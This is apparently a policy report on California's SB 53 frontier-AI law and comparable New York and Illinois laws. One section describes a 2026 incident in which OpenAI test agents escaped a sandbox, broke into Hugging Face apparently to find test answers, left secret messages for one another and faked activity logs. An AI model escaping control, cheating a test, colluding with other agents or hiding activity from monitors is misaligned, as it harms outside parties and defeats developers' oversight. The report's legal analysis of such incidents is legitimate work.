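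California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports, the internal-use summaries or the reports from protected whistleblowers. The office must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The office and the Attorney General may share incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security.

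From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The reports should show lawmakers roughly how often companies report incidents. But because there are so few large frontier developers, officials may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

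### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They appear to have been looking for the answers to the test.

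About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own testing until days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

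At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the four definitions clearly support him:

- **Stolen weights.** There is no sign that anyone stole a frontier model's weights, or that the attack injured anyone.
- **Catastrophic harm.** The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk. But the known damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion.
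- **Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury.

Deception is much harder to rule out. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

SB 53's exception for safety evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the safety evaluation of OpenAI's models as a reason the law did not apply, but that test was designed to measure hacking ability. Unless it was also meant to see whether the models would fake their logs, the exception should not apply.

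The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents escaped, coordinated with one another and attacked an outside company, which is some evidence that a later failure could be far worse. But they were trying to cheat on a test and did limited damage, so an official could reasonably doubt that they had made a disaster on SB 53's scale materially more likely. The state's conclusion is defensible, though the law's wording does not settle the question.

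Snow also spoke about two weeks before OpenAI and outside investigators published their detailed reports. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true but does not explain why the faked logs fell outside the deception rule.

### Reactions in Sacramento

Wiener defended SB 53 in July, telling KQED that it was "meaningful and impactful" but that the work was not finished. In September, he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the stronger bill that Newsom had vetoed, would have covered the incident. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

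Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had held the August hearing, was more worried about compliance. She said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The confidentiality rules make it hard for anyone outside the government to find out.

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because the two companies disclosed it, and the outside investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that California would need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

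### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In a 2025 letter to Newsom, it had instead asked for a way to satisfy state requirements through federal or European commitments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. The letter doesn't support a description that strong, but OpenAI's position did change considerably.

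OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity throughout development. These proposals address a weakness in the law, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. But monitoring alone would not have made the July attack reportable. The Legislature would also have had to change the definition of a critical safety incident, or the state would have had to read the deception rule more broadly.

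Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, objected that the new requirements could burden smaller developers and create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and computing power and had delayed its research. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that OpenAI used much the same argument against state rules in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb the costs of compliance.

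The strength of the objection depends on whom the new rules would cover. If they applied only to large frontier developers, a startup would not have to comply until it passed the law's revenue threshold. If they applied to every frontier developer, they would also cover smaller companies, but only those able to train a frontier model. Such a company could cause the same kind of accident as OpenAI, so there is a good case for making it monitor its tests. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also gave OpenAI an advantage.

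### The November lawsuits

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

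The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state obtained the higher number through its investigation, and the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI still refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

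The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. SB 53 does not appear in the caption, the complaint's introduction, or the accounts of the suit by Xinhua, Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, and Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But the complaint's general allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies is not enough to call the suit the first enforcement of SB 53.

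Under the older laws, Bonta does not have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident, and he can ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for money penalties. He is also seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 does not prevent such a suit, because it leaves companies' duties under other laws in place.

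OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep cooperating with the Attorney General. Other labs have also disclosed incidents, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions.

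Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups seek court orders against the companies and also rely on that law.

### Which whistleblowers SB 53 protects

An employee may know about a dangerous test or a broken safety promise long before the state does. SB 53 adds whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code, but only for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify, but a salesperson who happened to see the results or an engineer with no responsibility for these risks would not.

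To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. These rules do not protect leaks to the press. The list of recipients does not include the Office of Emergency Services, although that office handles incident reports.

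Frontier developers may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or use a contract or company policy to prevent one. They must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information shows a danger or violation of the same kind. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. These quarterly reports make it harder for senior leaders to claim that nobody told them about a problem.

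If a dispute reaches court, the employee must first show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its motives.

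A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

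The whistleblower rules define a critical safety incident more broadly than the company reporting rules do. Their definition applies to foundation models generally, and it includes the theft of model weights if the theft leads to property damage, even if nobody is hurt. A security engineer who guards against such theft could therefore be a covered employee, although the company would have to report the theft to the state only if it led to injury or catastrophic harm. The broader definition affects who qualifies for protection more than what they can disclose, because a disclosure must still concern a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53.

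### Protection for everyone else

A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that lawmakers had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people in certain parts of a company, and to certain catastrophic threats. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. That risk is a reason to limit who employees can share secrets with, but it only weakly justifies excluding most staff from protection, since the law already directs disclosures to government authorities and people inside the company.

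"Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in any job who report to a government agency or a supervisor what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of its rules. Since a large frontier developer violates SB 53 by breaking its framework, an engineer or salesperson who reports a broken safety promise can have legal protection. The general law places the same heavy burden of proof on the employer.

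Employees outside the safety teams have the least protection when they see a danger that does not appear to break any law. Suppose an engineer with no safety role learns that a model has repeatedly escaped from tests, but has injured nobody and has not deceived the developer. SB 53 does not require the company to report those escapes. If the company has also followed its framework, the engineer may have no violation to report under section 1102.5. A covered employee who knew the same facts could report them to the Attorney General with SB 53's protection if they had reasonable cause to believe that the escapes revealed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

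## How does SB 53 compare with New York's RAISE Act and the rules that followed?

New York and Illinois based their frontier AI laws on SB 53, often word for word. New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and lets a regulator write new rules, but it has no whistleblower protections of its own. Of the three states, only Illinois will require outside audits, starting in 2028. California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, and a bill now in its Legislature would limit how fast the leading companies can use AI to build better AI. Congress or the courts could still override much of this state legislation.

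### The three versions of the RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act began as a stricter law than SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it, and the New York legislature passed it in June 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), this version covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. These companies could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

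Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The law she signed had the same text as the June bill, which lawmakers had promised to replace.

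The replacement bill passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill repealed the original article and substituted one taken largely from SB 53. It dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

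Cooley also lists annual audits and a section protecting employees among the provisions the amendment removed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions neither in its account of the amendment's changes, so both may have belonged to an earlier draft.

Comparisons of the two states' laws are often out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, July 2026) still attributed a 100-person harm threshold and a $100 million compute-cost test to New York's law, although the amendment had removed both.

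### The final RAISE Act and SB 53

The table compares SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Large frontier developers | More than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates | The same |
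| Academic exemptions | None | New York colleges and universities doing AI research; the Empire AI consortium |
| Frontier AI framework | Ten subjects | The same ten subjects, described "in detail" |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that one occurred; the same 24-hour rule |
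| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the regulator accepts |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to make rules | No general power; the Department of Technology recommends new definitions | Broad power, including over new reporting and publication duties |
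| Filings and fees | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement at least every two years and share the regulator's costs |
| Civil penalties for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing |
| Whistleblower rules | Protect covered employees; large developers need an anonymous reporting channel | None |
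| Outside audits | Not required | Not required |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The best-known difference is New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours can start before the developer has decided that an incident qualifies, because facts supporting a reasonable belief are enough. This makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by prolonging its internal review.

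But New York copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so its shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside that definition. If New York officials interpret it as California officials did after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they would also conclude that the company had nothing to report.

The regulator's powers may matter more in the long run. New York's office can adopt rules itself, while California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports, and the Legislature has to pass a bill to change what they contain. The rules suggested in New York's statute include requiring more information after an incident and requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. The Department of Financial Services also has years of experience regulating cybersecurity, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects it may seek a similar leading role in AI. The office could not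 bring back the audits and the deployment ban as reporting rules, but it could make New York's disclosure requirements considerably stricter than California's without new legislation.

Unlike California, New York will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. The filing requirement resembles a license, but a company can get on the list without showing that its models are safe.

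New York's penalties are higher than California's only for repeated violations. A company that committed ten violations could owe up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. In both states, smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty for breaking the main rules.

California gives whistleblowers more protection than New York. An employee in New York who reports a danger must rely on the state's general labor law, while a covered employee in California also has SB 53's protections. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also lists these protections as unique to SB 53.

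### What Illinois adds

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires an outside audit, an idea California dropped in 2025. Its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk match SB 53's. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. From then on, a large frontier developer must retain an independent auditor every year. The text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how this works:

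- The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes.
- Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results.
- The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.
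- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

These audits would provide the outside check that SB 53 lacks. For example, an auditor would probably have had to take a position on the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

But an Illinois audit checks whether a company follows rules that are mostly its own, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to avoid losing the client even if the fee does not depend on the result. Companies may restrict how auditors take notes or remove documents, which is sensible for cybersecurity plans and similar material but could slow a thorough audit.

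Illinois combined this with features of both earlier laws. Like New York, it has a 72-hour reporting deadline, disclosure statements, fees and a $3 million maximum penalty for later violations. A company can also face a penalty for skipping its audit. Like California, Illinois protects covered employees and requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports of violations of the new act.

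Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "what is essentially a national framework". This fits the disclosure rules, because when a developer publishes a framework for California, everyone can read it. But whistleblower protection still depends on the state, and so will the duty to hire an auditor.

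### Auditors and Newsom's executive order

California now has laws about auditing AI, but none requires frontier developers to undergo an audit of catastrophic risk. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that by mid-September 2026 Newsom had signed bills on independent audits. Two of that year's laws concern the auditing industry itself.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system in which the state approves independent verification organizations to assess AI. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an assessment under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. This gives companies a reason to have their AI assessed without granting them immunity. The state must set its criteria for approving these organizations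 by 1 May 2027.

Starting in 2029, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, will require AI auditors to join a state register and meet standards for independence and reporting. Under the 2025 version, as described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, auditors also could not stop their employees from taking information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to enact a law on independent verification of AI. California is building a supply of qualified auditors before it requires frontier developers to use them. That order makes some sense because a mandatory audit is of little use if nobody competent can do it. But while audits are voluntary, they will mostly attract companies that expect to do well.

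After the Hugging Face attack, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out the audit laws faster, in Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September 2026. According to Moses, the order also called for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded inside companies, "kill switches" for shutting models down, and broader incident reporting. The state report of 18 November, which recommended baseline standards and independent testing, appears to be the result.

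### The "speed limits" bill

Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, have proposed going much further. Becker's office announced what it called "AI pacing legislation" on 4 December in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, and he introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act three days later. Its popular name comes from a headline about "speed limits" on CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

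The bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build still better ones. The worry is that this process could move faster than people can test or control the resulting models. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes three main requirements for the leading developers:

- They could devote only a limited share of their computing power to recursive self-improvement.
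- They would have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models.
- They would publish monthly reports comparing the computing power they spend on safety with what they spend on making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the figures.

The Office of Emergency Services would review the limit and the waiting period every quarter and could adjust them. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name, and that he was still working out what the evaluations would cost. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, are also sponsoring this bill.

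SB 53 lets developers decide how quickly to build more powerful models, as long as they follow and disclose their own rules. Under Becker's bill, the state would make part of that decision. The bill would also turn an emergency agency that mainly collects reports into a regulator of AI research, and the agency would probably have to acquire the expertise to do that job.

The cap's effect will depend largely on the definition of self-improvement. A developer might use a model to write training software, generate data or check experiments. Counting all of that could restrict ordinary research, while counting little of it could let a company keep automating its research under the cap. The waiting period seems easier to enforce because it applies to a specific new model, though a company might try to avoid it by describing the model as a minor update.

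Other lawmakers may want even stricter rules. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. Newsom will not sign or veto any of these bills, because Xavier Becerra succeeds him as governor in January. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028. An urgency clause would make it take effect sooner but needs a two-thirds vote.

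### How SB 53 deals with federal and local law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. This clause changes little, because the US Constitution already gives valid federal law priority over state law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not create its own version of SB 53.

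SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services would first have to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, rule or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to California's incident rules, or stricter. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal standard, and would violate SB 53 if it failed to meet it.

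This option spares companies from reporting the same incident under two sets of rules, but they must still publish a framework and follow it.

New York's version works the same way, except that developers must send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time. A federal standard could satisfy Illinois's law more broadly, but only if it also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

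### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

The current dispute began before SB 53 took effect, when Congress was considering adding a preemption clause to its annual defense bill in November 2025. California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general who opposed the clause (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

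In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". It calls for an AI Litigation Task Force and limits on some federal funding for states that enforce certain AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to preempt it.

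Without a new federal statute, a challenger could obviously argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce more than courts allow under the Constitution's Commerce Clause. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the RAISE Act might survive such a challenge more easily than SB 53, because the RAISE Act expressly applies only to models with some connection to New York. SB 53 has no such express limit, but Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply beyond its borders.

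In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development", a description that fits SB 53. Congress does not appear to have done so. Moses wrote in November that the Justice Department's task force was targeting California's laws, but no court appears to have blocked SB 53. On 7 December Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance with the law, and that he did not expect Congress to pass anything like Becker's bill soon.

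A federal law would not necessarily be weaker. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. The White House was moving the opposite way. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met Trump at the end of September and endorsed a federal approach that favored industry self-regulation over government oversight.

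### One national rule or state rules?

Supporters of a single national rule usually argue that differing state laws waste time and money. Wiley Rein describes the RAISE Act as another distinct state standard, at odds with the administration's preference for comprehensive federal legislation. A developer will soon have to deal with agencies in three states, two reporting deadlines, and separate filings in New York and Illinois.

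So far, though, these three laws are weak evidence of a damaging patchwork. They share the same main definitions and require nearly the same documents. Cooley thinks companies can use one approach to comply in both California and New York, if they account for the differences. A developer could meet the main deadline in all three states by reporting every incident within 72 hours. A few extra filings are a minor cost for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

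The argument is stronger against laws that might come next, such as Becker's bill. A company cannot easily train a model at one speed for California and another for the rest of the country, so the bill could slow AI development everywhere. People in other states would share the drawbacks as well as any gain in safety, but they could not vote for California's legislators. If another state adopted a different cap or definition, companies might be unable to comply with both laws. Congress could set one limit for every American developer, and the federal government is better placed to negotiate limits with other countries.

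The main argument for state action is that Congress has not passed a comparable law. In a November 2025 letter to Congress, Bonta argued that federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add protections. States can also learn from one another. Illinois adopted California's framework requirement and added audits, and in a few years lawmakers elsewhere will be able to see whether those audits find problems.

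Preempting SB 53 without replacing it would remove public duties that the largest developers already meet, in exchange for a modest saving. A federal law that matched SB 53 and added real verification would be better than three overlapping state laws, because it would also protect employees and require audits in states that have passed nothing. It is harder to say whether that law should also stop states from going further. For disclosure and whistleblower rules, a federal minimum that states could exceed makes sense, because a company can usually satisfy the strictest state without much trouble. The case for a single national rule is much stronger for limits on how fast companies may develop AI.
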